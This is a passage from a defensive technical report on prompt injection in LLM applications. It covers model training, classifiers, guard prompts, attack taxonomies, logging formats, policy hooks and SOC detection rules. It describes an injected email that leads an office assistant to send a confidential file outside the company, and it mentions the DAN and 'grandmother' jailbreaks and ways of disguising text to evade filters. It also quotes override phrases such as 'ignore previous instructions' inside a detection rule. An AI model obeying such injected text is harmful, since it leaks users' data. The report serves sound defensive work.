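StruQ, short for structured queries, defends against counterfeit markers. The software uses reserved markers to put the instruction and the data into separate slots, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to the same injected prompt, making it more likely to do the user's task and less likely to follow the injection. Companies that run their own model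 can use Meta SecAlign, a successor with downloadable weights, while those that rent one usually depend on whatever training the provider has done.

#### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. These results are for the finished model, so they cannot show how much any one training method contributed.

The results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The Decoder also reports that in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Attackers failed in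 all 129 scenarios that tested Opus 5 as a browser agent.

Those 129 failures are good evidence of progress. But if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the results would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also get far more than 15 attempts at a company that receives thousands of external emails a day.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the model is connected to. VentureBeat compared two sets of results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, a rate of 17.8% would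 make a breach almost certain within thirty tries. The model therefore probably resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and failed quickly in others, a difference that a single average does not show.

OpenAI's results also vary with the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers type their instructions into the chat and higher ones when the text arrives through tools and outside content. The office assistant is exposed mainly to attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching to a newer model may therefore be one of the most effective defences a developer has against injection, provided that someone tests the model with the application's own tools.

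### Classifiers before and after the model

An input classifier scores how much a piece of text, such as a user's message or a retrieved passage, resembles an injection. If the score is too high, the software blocks the text or removes it from the prompt. An output classifier checks the model's answer or proposed tool call for content such as parts of the system prompt. Other detectors require access to the model itself, because they check its internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted it from its task.

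An input classifier fails when a malicious request looks like normal business. "Please send me the current price list" is harmless from a colleague but may be an attempted theft from a stranger. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested this problem with malicious tool descriptions that presented a harmful action as necessary for the tool to work. A filter based on LlamaGuard reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o by only 15.3%, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The researchers suspect that the filter's instructions interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse.

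Both models are now old, and LlamaGuard is a general safety classifier, so a detector trained on injections might do better. But the experiment shows that adding a filter can make matters worse, so developers should test it together with the model it protects.

Products combine these measures in different ways. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven programs that connect to tools through MCP. Claude Desktop scans incoming data with classifiers before the model reads it. Cline and Continue, two coding assistants, rely on protective instructions in the prompt, and Langflow lets users add their own filtering step. The paper rates the risk as low to medium for Claude Desktop, medium to high for Continue and high for Cline. These ratings also reflect what each program can do without approval, so they do not measure the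 effect of the classifiers alone.

#### Why lists of forbidden phrases fail

The simplest filter searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It is fast, costs almost nothing to run, and stops people who copy well-known attacks. However, attackers can word the same instruction in an enormous number of ways. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> different fifty-token texts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more meaningful ones than any list could hold.

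*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that changing a text's language, script, formatting or word boundaries can get it past a word filter without changing its meaning. Converting text to a standard form before filtering catches some of these disguises, but not an injection that contains no suspicious phrase. For example, the email in EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, read like routine instructions to its human recipient.

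Phrase lists also block harmless text. A security newsletter that quotes an injection would trigger the filter, and so might a customer who writes "ignore my last message, I found the order number".

Trained classifiers recognise more wordings of an attack than a list does, but every kind of filter does much worse against attackers who adapt to it than against a fixed set of attacks.

### A test on a shop's chatbot

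*Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, January 2026) measured two of these defences separately and together. The researchers built a platform that lets small companies without security staff set up customer-support chatbots. An Australian retailer, All Table Sports, used it for a chatbot that answers questions using the company's product descriptions and policies.

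One defence was a set of guard prompts, which are standing rules in the system prompt. Under these rules, the model should treat the user's text as untrusted, look for attempts to override instructions, reveal hidden text, change the assistant's role or force a fixed output, and politely refuse if it finds one. The other defence was GenTel-Shield, a trained detector that blocks suspicious text before it reaches the model.

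The test used 250 harmless queries from the retailer's support records and 250 attacks, with three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Ministral-3B). The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Xie and colleagues report.

| Defence | Attacks caught, of 250 | Harmless queries blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3, depending on the model | 0 |
| Guard prompts | 249 or 250 | 0 |
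| GenTel-Shield | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

The row without defences counts attacks that the model intercepted. A model that ignored an injected instruction and answered the customer's question would probably count as having missed the attack, so the row does not show that nearly every attack caused harm.

The guard prompts' near-perfect score also calls for caution. The researchers refined the prompts through repeated tests against known injection patterns, and they warn that such prompts may not work for other businesses or against new attacks. They adapted the test attacks to the shop from the study that introduced GenTel-Shield, so the test may favour that detector. The guard prompts also check only the user's input, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch instructions in a retrieved document.

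The study does support combining the detector with the guard prompts. The guard prompts caught all 46 attacks that the detector missed, and the detector caught the one attack that the guard prompts missed with GPT-4.1-mini. The detector also gave the same results with all three models and needed no rewriting for the shop, which matters to a platform with many customers.

### Where to set the threshold

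The developer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks any text that the classifier scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages from customers. The scores of attacks and harmless messages overlap, so no threshold can prevent both missed attacks and wrongly blocked messages.

At the setting used in the chatbot study, GenTel-Shield missed 18.4% of attacks. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless queries it blocked, was 0.4%. At that rate, a shop that receives a thousand questions a day would refuse about four customers. But the estimate rests on a single blocked query, and the true rate could be as high as about 2%, or twenty customers a day. Customers who correct themselves or ask for an answer in an exact format are more likely to be refused, because they resemble attackers.

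The better setting depends on what a missed attack could do. If a shop's chatbot can only quote public product information, a missed attack may produce an embarrassing answer, while each refusal may cost the shop a sale. If the office assistant can send company files, a missed attack is much more harmful. But after a false alarm, the employee may never learn that a customer wrote.

An application can respond to a suspicious request without blocking it. OWASP's *Input threats* describes rules for deciding whether to take no action, filter automatically, slow or block a request, or pass it to a person. It also advises developers to revisit thresholds as risks change. The office assistant could, for instance, still summarise a mail with a middling score but lose its ability to send anything while that mail is in the prompt. A false alarm would then slightly inconvenience the employee, who would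 still have access to the message.

A filter and a resistant model can also each stop some attacks that the other misses. If a filter misses 18.4% of attacks and the model follows 2% of those that reach it, about 0.4% of all attacks succeed. This estimate assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but a request that looks like ordinary work may well get past both.

#### What a filter adds in delay

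Guard prompts give the model more text to process. In the chatbot study, they increased response times by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the servers. (The paper reports times of hundreds of seconds, which presumably cover a whole batch of questions, so only the percentages are useful.) Xie and colleagues did not time GenTel-Shield.

A separate input classifier delays the response by its full running time if the model waits for the result. Developers can instead run the two in parallel and discard the model's answer if the classifier flags the input, provided no tool call runs before the classifier finishes. An output classifier causes a more noticeable delay in a chat window, because the software has to hold back text that it would otherwise show as the model writes it.

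The delay grows with the number of texts an agent reads. If one check takes a tenth of a second, an assistant that reads thirty emails one after another takes three seconds longer. That hardly matters for a morning summary, but a voice assistant or code-completion tool needs to respond much faster.

### How much of the attack space the tests cover

A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested. Damianakis and Psounis propose PIAtlas, which classifies injections by the part of the text that an attacker changes to get the same request accepted. The researchers collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets. They then used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and another 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where attackers could try again after seeing a defence succeed. On a sample of 300, the model's labels closely matched one researcher's.

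The table gives the share of templates that use each approach. One template can use several.

| What the attacker changes | Defence aimed at it | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Instruction-hierarchy training, detection of drift from the task | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source of the text | Marking, structured queries | 35% | 76% |
| How easily a check can read the text | Decoding and standardising text before the check | 5% | 69% |
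| The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | Training against persuasion, checking authority outside the prompt | 29% | 67% |
| The situation, such as a fictional role | Training on such situations, limits on roles | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the answer | Output classifiers, checks on format | 8% | 12% |

An approach counts as covered if at least 5% of the templates use it. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the CaMeL results, covers four of the six approaches, as does AgentDyn. Two other common agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, cover two each. None of the four benchmarks includes an attack that changes the situation. Evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign used attack types from a collection that covers only two approaches. The only two sources that cover all six with genuine injections are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

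The largest gap is in disguised text, which appears in 69% of the competition's templates and 5% of those in the benchmarks. A filter can therefore score well on a benchmark that contains almost no disguised text, even though attackers use it against filters. This matters less for a fixed plan, which does not depend on recognising injections.

Coverage does not measure danger, though. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen disclosed incidents, and none used more than three of the approaches. Only one or two involved disguised text, depending on whether documented variants count. Many of the incidents depended mainly on how the text or the stolen data travelled, for example through an image address. Thirteen cases are too few to show which gaps matter most. LLMail-Inject concerns only email, but it is probably the more relevant sample for a product like the office assistant.

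### What Germany's BSI recommends

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* in November 2025. The BSI uses "evasion attacks" to mean attacks on a running model, including prompt injection. The announcement quoted in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) is aimed at developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that operate a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT.

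Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs* sets out the guide's countermeasures on four levels:

- **System and model:** filters before and after the model, structured prompts or delimiters, and training that makes the model more resistant.
- **Data and execution:** sandboxes and least privilege.
- **External interaction:** design patterns such as dual LLM and plan-then-execute, and strict limits on the actions a model can trigger.
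- **Organisation and management:** labels on model-generated data, traceable grounds for decisions, and procedures for responding to incidents.

Marking, training and filtering all belong to the first level. The BSI also suggests a baseline for organisations that are just starting, which includes minimising the model's power to act, labelling data, recording the reasons for actions and using structured prompts. Hussain does not list filters among these measures. Leaving filters until later is sensible because structured prompts take little work and limits on actions still help when the model follows an injection, whereas a filter needs testing, a threshold and somebody to deal with its mistakes.

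The BSI does not present any of the measures as sufficient. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes its warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution". According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI checked that existing tools or software libraries provide the countermeasures. This shows that developers can obtain them, but not how well they work. The same summary advises readers to follow new research, because the value of each measure depends on the case and attacks will keep changing.

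In May 2026, the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, jointly published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. Zero trust means trusting no component by default. The principles recommend limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. For the office assistant, this means that an email remains untrusted even after it passes a filter, and that the employee still has to approve sending a confidential file.

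## Gateways, runtime hooks and logs

When an injection gets past both the filter and the model, the SOC can find it only if software has recorded what happened. The mail server's log shows only a successful delivery. The application holds the employee's question and the outsider's mail while it works, but the SOC receives them only if something sends them as telemetry. The application, an LLM gateway or a runtime hook can do this. A gateway carries the company's model traffic, and a runtime hook calls outside code at a set point in an agent's work.

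### What to record at each stage

Zhang and colleagues list the records that could expose each of fourteen kinds of threat. The table condenses their lists and applies them to the office assistant.

| Stage | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question arrives | User, session, text, length, number of invisible characters | Direct injection, disguised text, oversized requests |
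| 2. The client lists the tools | Tools on offer and the format of the service's replies | Instructions in a field that should hold only data |
| 3. The client sends the prompt | Model, the parts of the prompt and their order | Outside text in the last position, where models give it extra weight |
| 3*. Retrieval and memory | Document identifiers, source, author, last change, rank, access decision; every change to memory | A poisoned document, a file the user may not read, a false note in memory |
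| 4. The model answers | Requested tool calls, number of steps, tokens used | Loops, and one question that sets off dozens of calls |
| 5. The client runs the tools | Tool name, arguments, result, error, duration | Unusual recipients or files, instructions in a result |
| 6. The client adds the results | Which results went into the prompt, and where | The route by which outside text reached the model |
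| 7–8. The answer goes out | Refusals, scans for personal data, what the software removed | Leaks, and filters that an update has switched off |

Refusals and failed calls are worth logging, although developers easily leave them out because nothing seems to have happened. An attacker who needs twenty attempts fails nineteen times first, and Zhang and colleagues count repeated attempts to get round a refusal among the signs of misuse. A tool call blocked by a rule is even more informative, because it shows that the model had already accepted the attacker's instruction or made a serious mistake.

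The origin of retrieved text is as important as its content. If the log contains only the words of a passage, an analyst who finds an injection there cannot tell who put it in the company's documents or which other employees received it. With the document's identifier, a hash of the passage and the date of its last change, the analyst can answer both questions. (A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code.)

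Zhang and colleagues propose collecting far more than most companies could, and they present this as a position, not the result of a trial. A company that rents its model could not, for example, follow the model's internal states over a conversation, as they suggest. Other items, such as a score for how much a text resembles an instruction, come from classifiers and have the same errors as any filter. The facts in the table (who asked, what the model read, which tool ran and with what arguments) are easier to collect and harder to dispute.

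### A sample record for the mail assistant

The record below describes the last step of the attack on the price list, when a rule blocked the attempt to email the file out. It is a simplified version of the examples in OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, with some fields added.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T08:14:07Z",
  "activity_name": "Tool Execution",
  "status": "Failure",
  "user_id": "employee-417",
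  "agent_id": "mail-assistant",
  "session_id": "session-789",
  "turn_id": "turn-2",
  "step_id": "step-4",
  "request_ref": "store/request-3306",
  "tool_call": {
    "name": "send_mail",
    "to": "orders@example.net",
    "attachment": "doc-2291"
  },
  "sources_in_prompt": [
    {"id": "mail-88213", "origin": "external"},
    {"id": "doc-2291", "origin": "internal", "label": "confidential"}
  ],
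  "policy": {
    "id": "outbound-mail",
    "version": 7,
    "verdict": "deny",
    "reason": "confidential_to_external"
  }
}
```

The session covers everything the employee did with the assistant that morning, the turn is one request with its answer, and the step is one action within the turn. An analyst can use these identifiers to find the earlier steps, in which the assistant fetched the mail and searched for the price list. `request_ref` points to the employee's question in a separate store. If the send had succeeded, the record would also need the mail server's identifier for the outgoing message so that the analyst could match the two logs.

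OWASP's examples have no field for the employee. The user field contains the agent's name, "CustomerServiceAgent", so an analyst cannot tell whose session it was when a thousand people share the assistant. The examples also have a "reasoning" field, with entries such as "User requested customer information". A SOC should treat that field with suspicion if the model writes it, because an injection that changes what the model does can also change its explanation.

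The list of sources shows what was in the prompt, but not which part of it caused the call. If the assistant had put thirty unread messages in one prompt, the record would list all thirty. Software that tracks where each value came from, as CaMeL does, can narrow the list, for example to the message that contained the recipient's address. IETF's working draft *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026) likewise warns that the most anomalous event may not be the cause of a failure. It also warns that telemetry an agent generates can be incomplete or wrong. The client's ordinary code should therefore write the record, using the actual tool call.

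### Common formats and their current status

A SIEM can apply one rule to many applications only if their records use the same names for the same things. Several groups have defined such names for AI, but most of their definitions are still provisional.

Many developers already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, to find slow or failing parts of an application. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and named attributes, and links all the spans of one request through a shared trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define attributes for model calls, retrieval and tools, such as `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.tool.name`.

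The default settings omit much of what a SOC needs. Tool arguments, tool results, retrieved documents and prompt text are opt-in. An assistant using the defaults logs that it ran `send_mail`, but not who received the message or what was attached. The attributes for a model call include a conversation identifier but no identifier for the human user, so the developer has to add one.

OpenTelemetry labels its GenAI conventions "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release as of 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A detection rule that looks for the old name finds nothing in records that use the new one, and the SIEM may give no sign that the rule has stopped working. OpenTelemetry also tells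 existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default, so two applications in the same company can use different names while both following its guidance.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events of every kind, which makes it a more natural fit for a SIEM. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, published in March 2026, added AI fields for the model, the role of each message and the number of tokens. It also says that member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, backed OCSF in December 2025, with ratification as an international standard planned by June 2026. OCSF's maintainers have begun working with OpenTelemetry's to bring the two formats together.

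VentureBeat illustrates the new fields with a support chatbot that starts giving customers internal troubleshooting guidance. The security team could see which model handled each exchange and whether the token count had jumped. A jump might come from a large hidden prompt or from a long, harmless document, so the team would still need to know what the application had retrieved.

OCSF 1.8.0 does not cover everything an agent does. In OWASP's examples, the tool's arguments and the turn and step identifiers are in a section named "unmapped", so each company needs its own rules to read them. OWASP's drafts also classify agent events inconsistently. *AOS tracing with OCSF* puts an agent's tool call under event class 6003, while an example in OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* puts agent activity under class 3001.

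Elastic, whose software many companies use as a SIEM, has its own schema with `gen_ai` fields. It added these fields as a beta in version 9.1.0, and the field reference still marked them as "beta and subject to change" in June 2026. The schema keeps the older name `gen_ai.system` and lists OpenTelemetry's new name as an equivalent. In August 2026, Elastic's *OTel Alignment Overview* compared version 9.5.0 of the schema with OpenTelemetry 1.38, which predates OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions and retrieval span.

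*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes log records with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. Each record also contains a hash of the one before, forming a chain that breaks if a record is edited or deleted. This protects records after the software has written them, but it cannot reveal events that the software never recorded.

None of this is a reason to postpone logging. Wang advises teams to treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and to test it against the systems that receive them. For the office assistant, recording the recipient and the source mail matters more than which schema names them, because an engineer can translate field names later but cannot recover a value the application never recorded.

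### LLM gateways

A company with many LLM applications can send all their model traffic through an LLM gateway instead of persuading each developer to add logging. Each application calls the gateway as it would call the model. The gateway checks who is calling, applies limits, passes the prompt to a provider such as OpenAI or to a model on the company's own servers, and returns the answer. It can also log each exchange.

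Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* lists what a SOC can learn from a gateway: the user and application, the model and provider, the region that processes the data, the status, delay, tokens and estimated cost, and the results of any safety checks. The gateway can also keep the prompts and answers. Soto, who works on Splunk, a widely used SIEM, describes an add-on that converts records from two gateways, LiteLLM and Bifrost, into shared fields. The add-on also labels errors, retries, requests with high token counts and use outside office hours, and a SOC can build detection rules on these labels.

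A gateway can record an application's exchange with the model but little of what happens elsewhere in the application. In the office assistant, it would receive the prompt containing the outsider's mail, and then the model's request to send the price list. It would not record whether the client ran or blocked that request, and it would receive the result only if the client included it in a later prompt. It may also have no record of which message in the mailbox the text came from, unless the client passes along the identifier. Soto writes that gateways can capture tool calls, retrieval and memory access in a "properly instrumented agentic architecture", but that instrumentation takes developers a lot of work. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a gateway, says that planning, retrieval and tools inside the application need their own instrumentation. The gateway can record those steps only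 if developers send it the information or route their tools through it.

Some traffic never reaches the gateway. An employee may paste a contract into a public chatbot, a programmer may call a provider with a personal API key, and someone may run a small model on a laptop. A product that the company rents may call its own model from the vendor's servers. The gateway is the chokepoint Soto describes, through which all requests pass, only if the company has closed the other routes, for example by giving the providers' API keys only to the gateway and blocking direct connections to the providers.

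A gateway also concentrates risk. It can hold the keys to every provider and a copy of every prompt, so an attacker who breaks into it gains more than they would from any one application. If it fails, every application behind it may lose access to its model.

### Runtime hooks and the Agent Control Standard

A runtime hook runs inside the agent, where it has access to what a gateway misses. For instance, the client pauses before running a tool, passes the details to outside code and waits for a decision. Many agent frameworks already have hooks, but they differ between frameworks, so a security team has to rewrite each rule for every framework in use.

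The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to give them a common form. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). On 2 September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the standard had been donated to it. The standard has three layers.

**Instrument** defines the hooks. They cover the start and end of a session, the user's message, tool calls, reading and writing memory, retrieval, the creation of subagents and the response. At each hook the host, which is the software that runs the agent, describes the planned action to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. In Fogel's account the Guardian can permit, deny or modify the action, ask about it, or defer it. (TechIntelPro, in its report on the launch, names only allow, deny and modify.)

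*Agent Observability Standard*, apparently an earlier draft of the same project, illustrates modification with an agent that tries to read every column of a customer database. The Guardian rewrites the query to return only names and identifiers for the first hundred customers. In that draft, the Guardian can refuse a retrieval but cannot modify it.

**Trace** defines the records. It extends OpenTelemetry and OCSF with details about agents, so that each decision reaches the SIEM the company already has.

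**Inspect** keeps an agent bill of materials, which lists the agent's models, tools, MCP servers, memory stores and knowledge sources. Similar lists for ordinary software usually describe one finished version, but this one has to change when the agent picks up a new tool while running. If the office assistant acquires a file-sharing tool, for example, the SOC can learn of it before the tool is involved in an incident.

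A company does not have to adopt all three layers. The standard has a small mandatory core and optional additions, such as tracking the flow of data.

The standard is still at an early stage. According to the roadmap in a copy of the project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, version 0.1 consists of documentation and definitions. Version 1 adds working instrumentation and a sample Guardian, but an agent that supports denial and modification does not come until version 3. Vendors can build such functions sooner.

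#### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

On 2 June 2026, six days after the standard's release, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same abbreviation, ACS, and much the same purpose.

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Microsoft |
| What it provides | An interface between the host and a Guardian Agent, formats for logs, a live list of parts | A format for policies and the software that evaluates them |
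| Hooks | Session, messages, tool calls, memory, retrieval, subagents | Eight: startup, input, before and after a model call, before and after a tool call, output, shutdown |
| Decisions | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| Status | Version 0.1.0 at launch | Public preview |

Microsoft explains in its announcement that ordinary permissions are not enough for an agent, because the risk of an action can depend on what the agent has done before. A password that lets an agent post in a company's chat system is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary, but the same password becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

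Microsoft demonstrates the specification with an email agent that is not allowed to write to anyone outside the company. A short policy file contains one rule that applies before each tool call. The host submits a snapshot with the tool's name and the recipient's address, and the software returns "deny" if the address is outside the company. The file gives the same result in programs written in different languages. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a similar example in which calls can also go through with changes.

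According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the software keeps no state between checks. The snapshot must therefore contain everything the rule needs. If the developer of the office assistant doesn't include in the snapshot that the prompt contains an outsider's mail, a rule about outside mail cannot work. The specification also has no separate hook for memory, so the software can check a new note only if the assistant saves notes through a tool call or the host exposes them at one of the other points.

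### Who writes the policy, who enforces it, and what it costs

Microsoft intends the security or compliance team to write the policies and audit them in one place. The developer places the hooks, supplies the snapshots and makes the host obey the verdicts. The specification only returns a decision, so the policy has no effect if the developer forgets a hook or ignores a "deny". The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* divides the work in a similar way. The agent's platform exposes "middleware hooks", and a company enforces its policies through them.

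The host will reliably enforce a verdict in code even if the verdict is wrong. A rule that compares an address with a list is a deterministic control. But Microsoft also lets a classifier or another language model supply evidence to the rule, and a Guardian Agent could itself be a language model. In those cases the verdict may be wrong, so the developer has to measure its errors as with any filter.

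The agent also has to wait for each check. Neither Fogel nor Microsoft gives a measured delay. The example in *Agent Observability Standard* sends every decision to the Guardian over a network. Microsoft's software can run inside the application, so it should usually respond faster unless the rule calls an outside service. Its telemetry includes how long checks take, so a developer can measure the delay on the assistant's real workload.

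Another drawback is that the check itself can fail. Microsoft's software returns "deny" when this happens, so an attacker cannot get past a rule by making it crash, but a faulty rule can stop the assistant from sending any mail at all.

Most of the evidence of adoption comes from companies with a stake in these systems. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the Agent Control Standard and is adopting it in its own products. Microsoft's page includes endorsements from IBM, KPMG, the agent framework CrewAI and others. KPMG and Aviatrix mention taking part in a private preview. None of these statements includes the number of agents running under either system or what the hooks have stopped.

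### Personal data and secrets in the logs

A prompt can contain anything an employee works with. The office assistant's prompts will include customers' names, salary questions, contracts and occasionally a password sent by email. If the application logs full prompts, it copies this data into a system that a different group of people can read. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly while its logs store the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

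Vendors and standards bodies disagree about whether to log prompts and outputs by default. Elastic (2025) advises companies to log every prompt and its output, together with the surrounding context. Elastic sells software that stores such logs, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Under OpenTelemetry's default, software records no instructions, inputs or outputs. Software can also record them directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for test systems. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span, like the `request_ref` in the sample record.

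#### Redaction

Redaction removes or masks sensitive data before anyone can read it. Elastic describes filters that run inside the application and others that run when the log record reaches the central store. Redacting inside the application is safer because the sensitive data never leaves it, but the company can't recover the data if the filter removes too much.

Card numbers are easy to filter because they have a fixed format, but a remark about an employee's illness is harder to catch because it has none. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring redaction coverage, the share of fields labelled sensitive that the software masks before storing them, and investigating at once when it falls. This helps detect a broken filter, but it does not cover sensitive text that nobody has labelled, such as a password in the middle of an email.

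Redaction can also destroy evidence. An email address is personal data, but in the attack on the price list the recipient's address is the most important fact in the record. The software can replace each address with a code computed with a secret key. The same address always gets the same code, so an analyst can see that five employees' assistants tried to email the same unknown address, and a few authorised people can look up the address itself. The domain, such as example.net, can often stay readable.

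#### Access and retention

Few people in a SOC need to read employees' mail to sort alerts. The company can let analysts search the metadata and require a reason, or a second person's consent, before anyone opens the text. Zhang and colleagues also advise logging access to the logs, since someone who keeps looking up the same colleague's conversations may be misusing the logs. If analysts use a language model to summarise alerts, a prompt injection in the logged mail can reach that model too.

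Wang recommends settling several questions before turning on text capture, including where the text may go, how long the company keeps it and who can retrieve it. Nobody has established a correct retention period. Keeping text only briefly limits what a thief or a curious colleague can find, but some attacks work slowly. If the company deletes its memory records after thirty days, it can't trace a false note that an attacker planted two months earlier. The law may set a minimum retention period for some systems' logs.

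#### Storage

Agents produce a lot of text because every call to the model repeats much of what came before. Suppose the assistant puts thirty mails of 2 kilobytes each in the prompt and calls the model ten times to finish a task. The full prompts take up about 600 kilobytes, while ten records like the sample take up about 10 kilobytes. At 20,000 such tasks a day, the company would store 12 gigabytes of prompts or 200 megabytes of records daily. Saving each mail once and referring to it by its identifier would reduce the text to about a tenth. Relying on the copy in the employee's mailbox would save even more space, but the employee or an attacker may delete that copy.

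Companies often reduce telemetry by keeping only a sample of requests. That is fine for finding a slow database, but a SOC that keeps one request in a hundred will probably lose the one with the injection. OpenTelemetry addresses this in its advice on external storage, which is that the function that saves the text should run whether or not the span is sampled.

### Full text or metadata

Metadata alone could reveal the theft of the price list. Without including the text of the mail, the record shows a confidential file, an unfamiliar outside address, an external mail in the prompt and a blocked call. Metadata is also easier to search and compare over time. Microsoft's default telemetry, however, records too little for a SOC. It leaves out prompts, tool arguments and model output, so an analyst would learn that the rule on outgoing mail blocked something, but not which file or recipient was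 involved.

Without the text, however, the analyst cannot confirm that the mail contained an injection. The model might have mishandled an honest supplier's request for prices. The analyst also cannot search for mails with similar wording, since a hash finds only exact copies. Some attacks leave almost nothing in the metadata. If an injection makes the assistant give the employee a false summary, for example, the request, mail and answer all look ordinary in the record.

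None of these sources measured how many attacks a SOC would miss with metadata alone, so how much to log is a matter of judgement. For an assistant with access to company files and outgoing mail, a sensible arrangement is to send metadata for every step to the SIEM, including the recipients and file identifiers of every tool call, and to keep the full text for a shorter time in a separate store with restricted access. A chatbot that only answers questions from a public catalogue makes fewer tool calls, so metadata reveals less about attacks on it. But a successful attack can also do less harm, and customers may still type things they would not want the company to keep.

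## How a SOC detects attacks on LLM applications

The record of the blocked email is useful only if an analyst notices it among the others that reach the SIEM that day. Detection rules flag such records for analysts. For LLM applications, the rules look for suspicious text, linked events in one session, departures from normal behaviour, or effects outside the model.

SOCs have to write many of the detection rules for LLM applications themselves. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has templates for unusual token use in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, so *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) slightly overstates the gap when it says that ready-made SIEM rule packs do not yet cover the logs of LLM applications. But a general template cannot cover the tools and files of a particular product.

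### Suspicious text

A text rule searches logged prompts, documents and answers for wording that attackers tend to use. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* describes software that simulates an attack and then generates a rule for it. One simulated attack is a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training, in which the user tells the model to act as an unrestricted character called DAN. In simplified form, the rule is:

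```
search:    logs of the LLM application
alert if:  the text contains "ignore previous instructions",
           "DAN mode", "developer mode", "jailbreak"
           or "grandmother"
expect false alarms from: security researchers
```

"Grandmother" presumably refers to an old trick in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother who used to recite forbidden information. On a gift shop's chatbot, this entry would raise alerts for many ordinary customers.

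Attackers can also reword their text to evade a detection query, as they do to get past a filter in the product. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*, an early set of examples from Elastic, calls a similar query "very brittle". The query searches for requests that mention credentials and passwords, and for answers in which the model apologises and refuses. If a new model refuses in different words, the search for refusals stops working without an error message.

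Zhang and colleagues suggest two checks that depend less on a text's wording. The first is to compare each input with a version converted to standard characters, since a large difference points to hidden characters. The second is to count tokens per character, because disguised words tend to break into many short, rare tokens.

A SOC can also apply a text rule to old prompts, which a filter in the product cannot do. When researchers publish a new attack, analysts can search last month's prompts for it, if the company has kept them, and find employees who received it before it was published.

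### Linked events in one session

Each step in the theft of the price list looks like normal work. A session rule puts the steps together. Using the fields in the sample record, a SOC could write:

```
group by:  session_id, turn_id
step 1:    external mail enters the prompt
step 2:    the assistant fetches a file labelled "confidential"
step 3:    the assistant calls send_mail with an outside recipient
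alert if:  all three happen in this order
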